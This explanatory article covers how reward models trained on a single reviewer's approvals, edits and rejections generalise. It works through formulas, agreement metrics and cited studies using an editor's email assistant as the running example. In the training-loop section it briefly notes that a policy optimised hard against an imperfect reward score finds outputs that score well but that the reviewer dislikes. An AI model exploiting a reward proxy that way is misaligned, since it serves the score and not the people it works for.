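# How well reward models trained on one reviewer's approvals, rejections and edits generalise

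## What is a reward model trained on one reviewer's decisions?

A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's output, and the score should be higher the more a person favours that output. Engineers train one when they cannot write the goal as a formula, such as what makes an email good. Most people can read an email and say whether it is good enough, and a model can learn the pattern from enough of those judgements. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes reward models as proxy objectives that take in text and return a single score, which is then used in place of the person's judgement.

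A reward model trained on one reviewer's decisions learns from labels that all come from the same person, who went through the outputs one by one. This is a smaller-scale version of the usual approach, in which many people supply the labels. Lambert writes that professional workforces generate the data behind the most popular language models. A model trained on one reviewer learns that person's taste, along with their blind spots and occasional lapses. What it learns may or may not carry over to anyone else, or even to the same person a month later.

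### The policy and the training loop

The AI system that produces the outputs is called the policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and learns to favour those that earn reward. In that field, a policy is a function that takes a situation and gives a probability for each possible action. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and, in Lambert's setup, the action is the whole response.

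Training runs in a loop. The policy writes some outputs, the reviewer labels them, and training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the labels. The policy then writes many more outputs that no human reads, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the policy more likely to produce outputs with high scores. The reviewer then labels a fresh set of outputs, and the cycle repeats. Training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy, because a policy optimised hard enough against an imperfect score will find outputs that score well but that the reviewer would strongly dislike.

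A team can also use the scores without training the policy, to pick the best of several drafts or to decide which drafts a human must review.

### Approve, edit, reject

Some software already has a person review an AI system's actions before they take effect, and records the approvals, rejections and edits that this kind of reward model is trained on. LangChain's *human in the loop*, the documentation for a toolkit for building AI agents, describes a component that pauses the agent before an action that might need review and waits for a human decision. By default, the person can approve, edit or reject the action. For example, an approved email draft is sent exactly as written. A fourth option, respond, lets the person answer a question from the agent, but it doesn't judge an output.

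A magazine editor, for example, might review 1,000 emails drafted by her AI assistant. She approves 600, which are sent unchanged, edits 250 and sends her own versions, and rejects 150, sending nothing. This is a small dataset by industry standards. The early recipe for chat models, according to Lambert, trained the reward model on about 100,000 prompts, and InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner to ChatGPT, used 33,000.

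Approvals, rejections and edits carry different amounts of information. An approval shows that the draft met the editor's decision threshold, the point at which a draft is good enough for her to send, and a rejection shows that it did not. Neither shows how far the draft was from the threshold. An edit is more informative because the log then holds two versions of the same email, and the editor presumably prefers hers. However, a moved comma and a rewritten second half both count as "edit". Combining the three labels in one training formula requires some choices that are not obvious.

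Most reward-model research uses comparisons, in which labelers see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, often on a scale that engineers then reduce to A or B. Lambert points out that the chosen response is often just the better of the two, and that both may be wrong. The editor instead judged each draft on its own and never ranked them, so her log is more like the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give a chatbot's replies.

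### Three things the model may have to predict

Whether such a model generalises depends on what it has to predict. This could be the editor's decisions next month on new drafts, a colleague's decisions on the same drafts, or the editor's endorsement. Endorsement means her judgement of a draft after it has been sent and she has seen the reply and the outcome.

A reviewer's decision on a draft can differ from the decision a colleague would make, from how well the draft works once sent, and from the reviewer's own later judgment. Suppose a freelance writer asks for more time on an article, and the assistant drafts a two-line reply saying that Friday is no problem and that the editor is looking forward to reading it. The editor likes short, warm emails and approves it in a few seconds. The colleague who covers her inbox when she is away would have edited it, because he always mentions the reduced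 fee for late copy when he grants an extension. The writer takes "Friday" to mean Friday of the following week, and the article misses the issue. The editor rereads the email and wishes she had put in a date.

Suppose the reward model gives this draft a high score. The score correctly predicts the label the editor gives at review time, and it will probably do the same for the next email of this kind, unless the missed issue has changed her habits. It doesn't predict the decision of the colleague, who objects to the fee. It is also wrong about what the editor endorses, because of the problem with the date. Another thousand approvals of the same sort would not correct either error. They would only make the model better at predicting how much the editor likes short, warm emails.

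The log is also lopsided. Only the 600 approved drafts go out as the assistant wrote them, so the editor can observe the consequences of those drafts alone. Nobody finds out how the 150 rejected drafts would have been received.

### Measuring the match

Reward-model papers mostly report pairwise accuracy, which Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) define in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*. The model scores pairs of responses that it did not see in training, where one response in each pair is the preferred one. It earns one point when it gives the preferred response the higher score and half a point for a tie. Accuracy is the total points divided by the number of pairs, so random guessing gets 50% on average.

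The editor never compared two drafts, but pairing each of the 600 drafts she approved with each of the 150 she rejected gives 90,000 pairs. If the reward model scores the approved draft higher in 72,000 of them, its pairwise accuracy is 80%. This use of the measure is slightly unnatural, because the standard definition compares two responses to the same prompt, whereas these drafts answer different emails, some of which are easier to answer well.

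Pairwise accuracy also leaves out the decision threshold. In the standard model of preferences, only the difference between two scores matters, as Lambert notes, so adding ten points to every draft's score doesn't change the predicted preferences. A reward model could therefore rank the editor's drafts perfectly without showing which ones she would approve. Pairwise accuracy also overstates how well the model does when the task is to pick the best of several drafts. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models handle diverse preferences, also reports best-of-N accuracy, which counts an item as wrong if the model scores any other response above the correct one.

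To predict the decisions themselves, a team has to choose a cut-off score and count how often the model and the editor agree. Lump edits and rejections together as "not approved". A model that predicts "approve" every time is then right on 60% of the drafts without having read a word. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) makes this complaint about safety evaluations, where one label often swamps the other. Now suppose the editor reviews another 1,000 drafts, again approves 600, and a real reward model does this:

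| | Editor approves | Editor edits or rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicts "approve" | 540 | 160 | 700 |
| Model predicts "not approved" | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

They agree on 540 + 240 = 780 drafts, or 78%. Cohen's kappa, the best-known correction for chance, asks how much of that is more than luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement that two random guessers with the same approval rates would reach. Both would choose "approve" 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the time and "not approved" 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the time, so $P_e$ is 0.54. Kappa is (0.78 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.52, which means the model achieves roughly half of the agreement possible beyond chance. The model that always predicts "approve" has a kappa of zero. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it can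 be used with any number of raters and with missing labels.

Correcting for chance can change an agreement score a lot. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four AI judges labelled the same set of responses. They agreed on faithfulness 84.3% of the time, but the labels were so skewed that chance alone would have produced 74.7%, and kappa (in a version for several raters) was only 0.379. *Edit Recommendation* (2026) studies whether language models can anticipate the edits a user will request. A human annotator checked 100 verdicts from its AI judge, half "match" and half "no match", and agreed with 93 of them. Chance agreement was about 50%, so kappa was 0.86. If the labels had been as skewed as the legal ones, the same 93% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.72.

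Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most items, if nearly all the labels are the same. This is why *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also reports raw agreement. Kappa also depends on how chance agreement is defined, as *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* explains. The editor's kappa of 0.52 rises to 0.56 if chance agreement is calculated as if both raters chose labels by tossing a fair coin.

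*Balanced Accuracy* raises a deeper objection to kappa, which is that correcting for chance is irrelevant when one side's labels are the truth, and it is more useful to look at the model's accuracy on each class. In the table, the model correctly identifies 90% of the approvals but only 60% of the drafts that the editor would not have sent as written. The average is 75%, against 50% for a model that always predicts "approve". The 60% is the most worrying figure, because an automatic approver built on this model would have sent 160 drafts that the editor wanted to change or stop. The objection seems right for predicting the editor's own later decisions, which are the truth by definition, apart from her own inconsistency. Kappa is better for comparing the editor with her colleague, because neither one's decisions can be treated as the truth.

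### From one trainer's key presses to 900 comparisons

Reward models trained on one person's feedback predate chatbots. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced a framework called TAMER. A person watched a simulated agent play Tetris or attempt Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval. The software fitted a model to the key presses to predict how the trainer would react to any move, and the agent made the move with the highest predicted approval. Nine people trained Tetris agents and nineteen trained Mountain Car agents, without being told how the learning worked. The Tetris instructions that Knox and Stone posted allow about ten minutes for practice and fifteen for the real session.

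By the third game, the Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average, when most of the published alternatives had learned nothing. The best of those alternatives reached hundreds of thousands of lines per game after thousands of games, so one person's approval made learning faster but did not lead to the highest final skill. Results also depended on the trainer. In Mountain Car, agents with the five best trainers consistently beat the autonomous learners, while agents with the five worst did somewhat worse than one of the autonomous learners.

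Knox and Stone scored their agents by lines cleared and time to the goal because they judged that measuring directly against the trainer's approval was "impractical to impossible". TAMER is therefore good evidence that one person's approvals can produce a competent agent, but it doesn't show how well the model predicted that person's approval. Knox and Stone also suspected, but did not test, that a trainer's standards rise as the agent improves. They left tasks with delayed results for future work, and the editor's missed deadline is an example of a delayed result.

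Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to deep neural networks and replaced approvals with comparisons. The human watched two clips of the agent, each a second or two long, and picked the better one, partly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them. With 700 comparisons, simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Agents trained on 5,500 comparisons had mixed results on Atari games. In the best-known result, a simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour. No reward function for a backflip existed, so the researchers made the comparisons themselves and judged the outcome by watching the robot.

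Paid contractors did most of the other labelling. On Atari, their labels often worked only about as well as 40% fewer simulated ones. One possible reason Christiano and colleagues give is that contractors working on the same run were inconsistent with each other, which is a small early argument for having one reviewer. Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the labels at the start of training, so the reward model was trained only on early play. In Pong, the agent then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and the rallies went on forever.

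### Why teams still rely on one reviewer

Companies train reward models on one reviewer's decisions partly because preference data is expensive. Lambert gives a contract of about $500,000 as an example of a smaller purchase, and a small company will not spend that on its email assistant. But it often has one person who knows what a good output looks like and whose approvals accumulate in the course of the job.

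*How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (hamel.dev, 2025) advises most small and medium-sized companies to appoint a single domain expert as "benevolent dictator" over quality, such as a psychologist for a mental-health chatbot or a lawyer for legal document analysis. Having one judge avoids conflicting labels and stalled group decisions. If a team feels it needs five experts to judge one interaction, the product's scope may be too broad. Larger organisations, or those working across several cultures, may need more annotators, and the article advises them to measure agreement with kappa.

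This is practitioners' advice about annotating outputs, and no measured comparison supports it, but it is sensible because a single clear standard is easier to learn than two mixed together with nothing to show which is which. However, appointing a dictator only settles whose label counts. The editor's colleague still thinks the email should have mentioned the fee, and a log of only the editor's decisions doesn't record that.

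## How do approvals, rejections and edits become a reward function?

The editor's log holds 600 approvals, 250 edits and 150 rejections. To turn these decisions into scores, engineers assume that every draft has a hidden value to the editor and write down a formula for how likely she is to approve, edit or reject a draft of a given value. They then adjust the scoring model to make her actual decisions as probable as possible under that formula. The choice of formula matters because each one leaves out a different part of the log.

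The scoring model is usually a language model with a small addition. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) run the request and the response through a language model, then feed the list of numbers it computes at the end of the text to a small network that outputs a single number. In the formulas below, $r(x, y)$ is that number for a draft $y$ that answers a request $x$.

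### Approve or reject

The simplest method treats every decision as a yes or no:

$$P(\text{approve}) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - t\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Here $t$ is the editor's decision threshold, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A draft that scores exactly at the threshold has a 50% chance of approval, a draft one point above it has a 73% chance, and a draft three points above it has a 95% chance. The loss for each draft is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what she did. If the model gave approval a 73% chance, the loss is 0.31 if she approved and 1.31 if she didn't. Training adjusts the scoring model to reduce the total loss.

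The formula depends only on the difference $r - t$, so one person's log can't be used to distinguish high scores with a high threshold from low scores with a low one. Engineers usually set $t$ to zero, so that the learned score represents the whole difference. This causes no problems while the editor's standard stays the same. If she becomes uniformly stricter, every predicted approval probability will be too high, though the ranking may still be right, and the team can correct the model by re-estimating only $t$.

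Edits are hard to label as either approved or not approved. If "not approved" covers both edits and rejections, 250 of its 400 examples are drafts she thought worth fixing, and an email with a misplaced comma gets the same label as one she threw away. Counting edits as approvals is no better, since she didn't want to send those drafts as they stood.

### Reject below edit below approve

Statisticians have an old tool for labels that come in an order, such as mild, moderate and severe. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, bring it to reward modelling. The model still gives each draft one score, but two thresholds now cut the scale into three bands. With a lower threshold $a$ and an upper threshold $b$, the probabilities are:

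$$P(\text{reject}) = \sigma(a - r)$$
$$P(\text{edit}) = \sigma(b - r) - \sigma(a - r)$$
$$P(\text{approve}) = 1 - \sigma(b - r)$$

With thresholds at −1 and 1, a draft that scores 0 is in the middle of the edit band and has about a 27% chance of rejection, 46% of an edit and 27% of approval. A draft that scores 2 has about a 5% chance of rejection, 22% of an edit and 73% of approval. If the editor becomes stricter and both thresholds rise by one point, the second draft's chances become about 12%, 38% and 50%.

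The model learns the thresholds along with the scores. If it gave every draft a score of 0, the best-fitting thresholds would be −1.73 and −0.41, which reproduce her overall rates of 15% rejected, 25% edited and 60% approved. To predict her decisions better than those rates alone, the model has to use the text of the drafts. A colleague might agree with her about which drafts are better but approve fewer of them, and a model can represent this by using the same scores for both people and giving each their own thresholds.

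Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model puts every training example in the right band, the loss has no finite best solution. Scaling up all the scores and thresholds by the same factor makes the model more confident, and since it is never wrong on the training data, the loss keeps falling. They add a penalty on large values to stop this. A language model with billions of parameters can probably fit 1,000 labels perfectly, so the penalty is needed when training on a single reviewer's log.

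Afsharrad and colleagues applied their thresholds to differences between pairs of responses, which annotators had graded from "negligibly better" to "significantly better". Their models predicted the grade to within one level about 85% of the time. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) fitted an ordered model to single responses, which is a closer match to the editor's log. They used a language model to sort the user's message after each response in real chatbot conversations into levels of satisfaction, from outright rejection to explicit thanks. In a sample of 10,000 messages, about 82% expressed no opinion of the previous response, 17% were negative and 1% positive. After filtering, they had 186,000 responses labelled on a four-level scale.

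Their loss breaks the scale into yes/no questions (is this response above level 1, above level 2, and so on?), and the final score is one plus the sum of the "yes" probabilities. With the editor's three labels, the draft with a raw score of 2 has a 95% chance of being rated above a rejection and a 73% chance of being rated above an edit, so its final score is 1 + 0.95 + 0.73 = 2.68 out of 3.

The larger of Peng and colleagues' two models, with 8 billion parameters, scored 86.0% on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 95.1% for the best conventional reward model in their comparison. It scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can ignore superficial style, and the best conventional model scored 62.8%. So labels on single responses can train a respectable reward model without anyone comparing two answers. But the labels came from many users, and for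 a fixed amount of data, models trained on ten times as many users did consistently better. These benchmarks measure general preferences, so we can't tell from them whether extra users would help predict the editor's decisions.

Ranking approvals above edits and edits above rejections also assumes that drafts get worse in that order. This is often true, but whether the editor edits or rejects a draft also depends on how easy it is to fix. Promising the wrong fee in an email is a serious mistake, but she can correct it in two seconds, so she edits the draft. She rejects a polite, well-written reply if the original message needed no reply. A team could check the assumption by having her rate a few dozen drafts from each category.

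### Pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

An edit leaves two versions of the same email, which suits the standard method for comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, gives the probability that a person prefers version $y'$ to version $y$:

$$P(y' \succ y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y') - r(x,y)\big)$$

If the edited email scores one point more than the draft, the model gives a 73% probability that the editor prefers it. If it scores two points more, the probability is 88%. The loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability of the observed outcome, which for edits is always that the editor preferred her own version. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the formula as a special case of a broader model in which quality is a probability distribution rather than a single number.

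Both versions in an edit pair answer the same request, so anything about the request that makes a good answer easy or hard cancels out. This is an advantage over approvals and rejections, from which a model can learn that replies to angry contributors tend to be rejected without learning what makes such a reply good. However, the decision threshold also cancels out, as it does with pairwise accuracy, so a model trained on the 250 edit pairs alone cannot predict which drafts she would send.

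The two kinds of data therefore complement each other, and nothing stops a team from training one scoring function on both:

$$L = L_{\text{ordered}} + w \, L_{\text{pairs}}$$

The ordered loss covers all 1,000 decisions, and the pair loss covers the 250 edits. The team has to choose the weight $w$, which it can tune on decisions held back from training.

In an ordinary comparison the AI system wrote both responses, whereas an edit pair sets the system's draft against a human-edited version that is always labelled the better one. A reward model can fit such data by learning to recognise human-edited text and score it highly. It would then do very well on held-out edit pairs but badly at ranking two unedited drafts, which is its intended use. A team should test the model on the approved and rejected drafts before trusting it.

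### KTO: training the policy without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), uses pairs of outputs in which one is preferred. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only individual outputs labelled good or bad. It is named after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point.

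KTO starts from an implied reward, which compares the policy $\pi_\theta$ during training with a frozen copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from before:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This is positive if training has made the text more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The reference point $z_0$ measures how far the policy has moved from the frozen copy on the whole. Each output then has a value:

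$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta (r_\theta - z_0)\big) & \text{if the label is good} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta (z_0 - r_\theta)\big) & \text{if the label is bad} \end{cases}$$

Training maximises the average value. The constant $\beta$ controls how quickly the value levels off, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are the weights on good and bad examples. The reference point $z_0$ discourages crude changes to the policy. If a change raises the probability of an approved email but also alters everything else the policy writes, $z_0$ rises as well and the value barely increases. To increase the value more, training has to change the policy in ways that are specific to the approved email.

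The formula looks a lot like the approve-or-reject model, with $z_0$ in place of the threshold. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) shows algebraically that, for a simple yes/no classifier, KTO becomes a variant of logistic regression. But training estimates the approve-or-reject threshold from the editor's decisions, while $z_0$ comes from the policy's drift and doesn't reflect how strict she is.

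The weights compensate for an imbalance between approvals and rejections in the log. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that the total weight of the good examples be between 1 and 1.5 times that of the bad ones. With 600 approvals weighted at 1 each and 150 rejections, each rejection should get a weight between about 2.7 and 4. They suggest a higher weight on rejections when avoiding bad outputs matters more than producing good ones.

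In experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. With one 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers discarded up to 90% of the good examples, and KTO still did better than DPO with all the pairs. When they trained on one output per prompt, which removes any hidden pairing, KTO stayed ahead of DPO with 72% less data. This is good evidence that unpaired labels are enough to train a policy. However, the researchers derived the labels from comparison datasets, mostly with feedback from many people, rather than from approvals and rejections. They labelled the preferred outputs good and the others bad, and admitted that this was naive.

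KTO also learns little from examples that are very far from what the policy currently implies. A "good" email with an extremely low implied reward, for instance, has almost no effect on training. This helps with pooled, noisy data, where such an example is often a labelling mistake, but with one reviewer it could just as well reflect an unusual preference of hers. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge the risk of underfitting and suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data.

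### What an edit proves

The most cautious reading of an edit is that the new text is better than the old one. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, build a method on this alone. It doesn't require the edited text to be the best possible, or even good. They describe the quality of an edit by the share $\alpha$ of the possible improvement that it achieves:

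$$R(x,y') - R(x,y) \;\geq\; \alpha \,\big[R(x,y^*) - R(x,y)\big]$$

$R$ is the user's true reward, which nobody observes, and $y^*$ is the best possible text. If a draft email is worth 4, the best possible email 10 and the edited version 7, the edit closes half the gap, so $\alpha$ is 0.5. Some edits close less of the gap than $\alpha$ or make the text worse, and the full formula has an extra term for them.

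Tucker and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average gap between what the system writes and the best it could have written. The limit is the noise in the edits plus the mistakes of the method that learns from the pairs, with the total divided by $\alpha$, the fraction of the gap that an edit closes. The system still learns from small edits, but more slowly. The limit is five times as high when edits close a tenth of the gap as when they close half.

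The experiments used a language model trained as an expert on each task to simulate the user. In the version with the smallest improvements, the simulated user chose from several alternatives one that was only slightly better than the draft. On summaries of Reddit posts, the system trained on these minimal improvements beat the untrained one 67% of the time, with GPT-4 as the judge. A system trained on ordinary comparisons between two of its own outputs did so 56% of the time. On a general assistant task, the figures were 59% and 54%. The system still learned when the simulated user rewrote only the last five tokens (words or pieces of words). In a smaller experiment on film reviews, it learned even when about 40% of the edits had made the text worse.

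That tolerance for noise probably won't extend to a real editor's mistakes, because the simulated errors followed no pattern, while a real reviewer repeatedly misses the same kind of problem or "corrects" the same correct usage. Peng and colleagues' chatbot data shows how much such consistent errors can matter. Some users had complained when a chatbot rightly refused a harmful request, and a checking step fixed 572 such labels out of 186,000. Without that step, the smaller reward model's accuracy on tests where refusal was the right answer fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. About 0.3% of the labels had this effect because they were all wrong in the same direction.

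### One edit, three training signals

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) points out that one edit contains three kinds of feedback that researchers normally study separately. The policy can learn to imitate the edited text, which is supervised fine-tuning. The edited text and the draft can form a preference pair for DPO. The amount of editing can serve as a cost, usually the number of tokens that the user inserted, deleted or replaced. A model can learn to predict this cost from the draft, and the policy can then be trained to keep it low. Only the cost gives an explicit reward function, which is the negative of the predicted cost.

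For each use, they prove how much data is enough to come within a given distance of the best policy. In all three, halving the error takes about four times as many edits, but the results otherwise differ.

Some error can remain however many user edits a system learns to imitate. This error is larger when the original system was far from ideal and when users rarely turn a draft into the ideal text in one go. If users only partly correct drafts, the system learns to write partly corrected text. If they fix everything, little error remains and imitation is the best choice.

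Preference learning has no such floor, since a pair only shows which of two texts is better. It needs the logged pairs to cover the kinds of text the policy might write. If they leave out whole kinds, the amount of data required grows quickly. It also needs an assumption about how people edit, roughly that how much more often they turn text A into text B than B into A matches how much better B is.

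Learning from cost doesn't need that assumption. It works best when the cost follows a simple pattern and the original system produces near-ideal texts reasonably often. Misra and colleagues analysed this method but didn't run it, because the cautious cost estimate it needs is too hard to compute in general.

They tested the other two on summaries and emails. The language model Qwen 3 32B simulated a user with a hidden list of preferences, such as "structured, straight to the points, respectful". A "strong" user edited each draft to satisfy the whole list, while a "weak" user edited for only a few of the preferences each time. They trained the system on 20,000 logged summaries or 10,000 logged emails from one kind of user, then had it write 200 new texts for a strong user. The table gives the average amount of editing per text as a fraction of the draft's length, so lower is better.

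| Training method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing between trained policies | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

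The imitation results fit the theory well. On summaries, copying a strong user's edits nearly halved the amount of editing, while copying a weak user's edits barely reduced it. DPO gave the same result on emails with either user, but on summaries with a strong user it was worse than no training. Misra and colleagues mention that DPO's policies tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, which may explain some of the failure even though the researchers trimmed the repetitions.

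Adding the two losses together worked far better on summaries than either alone, but it didn't help with emails when the edits came from a weak user. The last row is a safer option. The team trains all three policies, and during use a selection rule tries each one, measures how much editing it causes, and increasingly picks the one that needs least. Trying the worse policies causes some extra editing. Misra and colleagues favour this option because its worst result was closest to the best available method, but its gap of 0.159 was effectively tied with the 0.161 for the added losses. When a different language model played the user at test time, the gaps were also close, at 0.086 and 0.096. A team shouldn't rely on imitation or pairs alone before it knows how thoroughly its reviewer edits. The editor has made 250 edits, not 10,000, so she may also be well outside the range where these comparisons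 hold.

### A written description instead of a score

Another approach describes the reviewer's preferences in words instead of learning a reward function. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduces a framework called PRELUDE and an algorithm called CIPHER. When the user edits a draft, CIPHER prompts a language model to describe the preference that would explain the changes, for example "bullet points, brief". It stores the description with a numerical summary of the document. For a new document, it finds the most similar earlier ones, merges their descriptions and adds the result to the prompt for the next draft, without changing the underlying model. If the user changes little or nothing, it keeps the description it used for that draft.

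Gao and colleagues used the two tasks that Misra and colleagues later adapted, summarising documents and writing emails from notes. GPT-4 played the user. Its preferences depended on the source of the document, which the system was not told. It preferred bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a story for young children for news articles. In each round, GPT-4 first decided whether the text already met the preference, and edited it only if it didn't. Gao and colleagues added this check because GPT-4 otherwise edited every text, even those that were already fine.

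Over 200 rounds, CIPHER cut the total amount of editing by 31% on summaries and 73% on emails, compared with a system that learned nothing. Each figure is for the best of four variants on that task, and the variant that did best on summaries cut editing on emails by 68%. A system given the true preferences needed far less editing, about a fifth as much as CIPHER on summaries. CIPHER's descriptions of the preferences were also less accurate than these reductions suggest. In the variant with the 73% reduction, the description was closer to the correct preference than to the three others in only 36% of rounds, compared with 25% for guessing.

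An editor can read a written description and cross out what is wrong, which is a big practical advantage. But the description doesn't rank drafts or predict approvals by itself. A team would need another model to judge drafts against it, and that model would add its own errors.

*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) criticises PRELUDE because some of its hidden preferences, such as "clear", describe what a language model does anyway. The amount of editing also had a correlation of only −0.43 with the accuracy of the inferred preference. The paper further objects that the draft influences the edit, so in its own benchmark the user writes each text from scratch. Its method, PROSE, keeps revising its description of the user's preferences until the system's text resembles the user's. On this benchmark, PROSE beat CIPHER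 by 33% of the gap between having no information about the preferences and having the true ones. Putting the user's earlier texts in the prompt without any description did better than PROSE on average, and combining the two did best.

### Simulated editors and real ones

Language models made all the edits used to train these systems, and people took part only in small checks afterwards. For instance, Gao and colleagues had three people edit 20 outputs but told them which preference to enforce, so the check measured how well the text fitted a given instruction rather than the editors' own taste.

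Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, ran a simplified version of PRELUDE with simulated and human users. In the simulation, GPT-4o adapted summaries for audiences such as young children or busy managers, and two methods of learning from its edits beat the baseline after a single example. Then 30 people did the same task with ten summaries each. Putting earlier edits in the prompt brought no significant improvement. Keeping a running list of preferences did seem to help, but everyone in that group had apparently just cut sentences with little or no rewriting, and Gröner and Chiou don't trust the result.

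People and GPT-4o edited differently. For the children's audience, summaries edited by people averaged 88 tokens, while GPT-4o's simulated edits averaged 157. People also rated how suitable each original summary was, but these ratings correlated at only −0.32 with how much they then changed, so a light edit could mean either that the draft was good or that the editor was tired.

This was a small study, with 8 to 13 people in each group and instructions not to spend too long on any summary. Gröner and Chiou also excluded 16 people who left the first summary unchanged, which seems strange because leaving a text alone is one of the decisions that matter, though they report that looser rules led to the same conclusions. Even so, the study makes the savings found with simulated users look optimistic. It also casts doubt on the assumption behind Misra and colleagues' preference results. People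 can delete a sentence in a second but need a minute to write one, so they will cut more often than they add, even when both would help equally. A model that treats every edit purely as a preference would learn that they always prefer shorter text.

### What never reaches the log

A reward model learns only from drafts that the reviewer saw. If the assistant never writes a formal email, the log contains no labels for formal emails, and the model's score for one is a guess. Researchers on recommender systems have dealt with this problem for years, because people can only click on what a website shows them. Their usual correction, which *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes, weights each label by one divided by the chance that the item was shown. Suppose an editor sees every draft email to outside contributors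 but only a random tenth of those to colleagues. Each label on an email to a colleague should then get a weight of ten. When the chances are small, a few labels get very large weights and the estimates become unstable. The correction can't recover the editor's view of formal emails that were never shown, because there are no labels to reweight.

Silence causes a related problem. Wang and colleagues study feedback such as copying a chatbot's answer, and write what the log records as a product:

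$$\text{recorded approval} = \text{liked it} \times \text{acted on it}$$

A blank in the log can mean that the editor disliked the draft or that she liked it but didn't click "approve". Suppose she likes 80 of 100 drafts but approves only 40 of them and pastes the other 40 into her own mail program. The log then shows 40 approvals and 60 blanks. If the team counts blanks as rejections, two thirds of those rejections are drafts she liked.

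Wang and colleagues train two models together, one for whether the user likes a response and one for whether the user would give feedback on it. Each response without feedback then counts as partly liked and partly disliked. They prove that this removes the bias if the estimated probabilities are correct, which is doubtful because nobody observes the two factors separately. Their tests also simulated the users' silence. Software that pauses until the reviewer decides, like LangChain's component, avoids most of the bias from missing feedback, which is much better than correcting for it afterwards.

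A rejection also comes without a reason. The editor may have rejected a draft because it was rude, because it went to the wrong person, or because the writer had since phoned and no longer needed an answer. In the last case nothing was wrong with the draft, but training still lowers its score and the scores of drafts like it. With only 150 rejections, a handful of these can make the reward model less accurate. Picking a reason from a short list would take the editor a few seconds each time.

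Approvals and edits have the opposite weakness, because they give little information about quality beyond good enough. The reviewer gives an acceptable draft and a perfect one the same click, and may do the same for one she never read. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues make this point about PRELUDE, where a text that satisfies 65% of the user's preferences can look the same as one that satisfies them all. When she edits, she stops once the email is fit to send, so the edit shows only that her version is better than the draft and above her threshold. The labels therefore give a lot of information about where the threshold is and little about differences above it. If the team then uses the reward model to pick the best of ten drafts, most of which she would have approved, it is relying on the part of the scale where the labels are least informative.

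Finally, the log doesn't record which change in an edit mattered. Suppose the assistant tells a photographer that the shoot is on Tuesday and signs off with "Warmest regards!". The editor changes the day to Thursday, which corrects a fact, and the sign-off to "Best", which is a matter of taste. The sign-off is the larger change by edit distance, although the wrong day would have made the photographer miss the shoot. The preference pair doesn't separate the two changes, and since every email has a sign-off while the date of the shoot comes up once, the reward model will learn the sign-off. It couldn't learn the date from the text anyway, because nothing in the draft shows that Tuesday is wrong. It would need the editor's calendar. A team that wants its reward model to catch factual mistakes has to give it the facts along with the draft, and it would also help to log factual corrections separately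 from changes of style.

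## How consistent is one reviewer when shown the same item again?

Suppose the editor approves a draft on Monday, then edits the same draft when it turns up again on Thursday. A reward model that sees only the draft gives it the same score both times, so it gets one of her two decisions wrong, and more training won't fix this. The highest accuracy any predictor could reach from the item alone is called the noise ceiling, and it is below 100% whenever a reviewer changes her answer on identical items.

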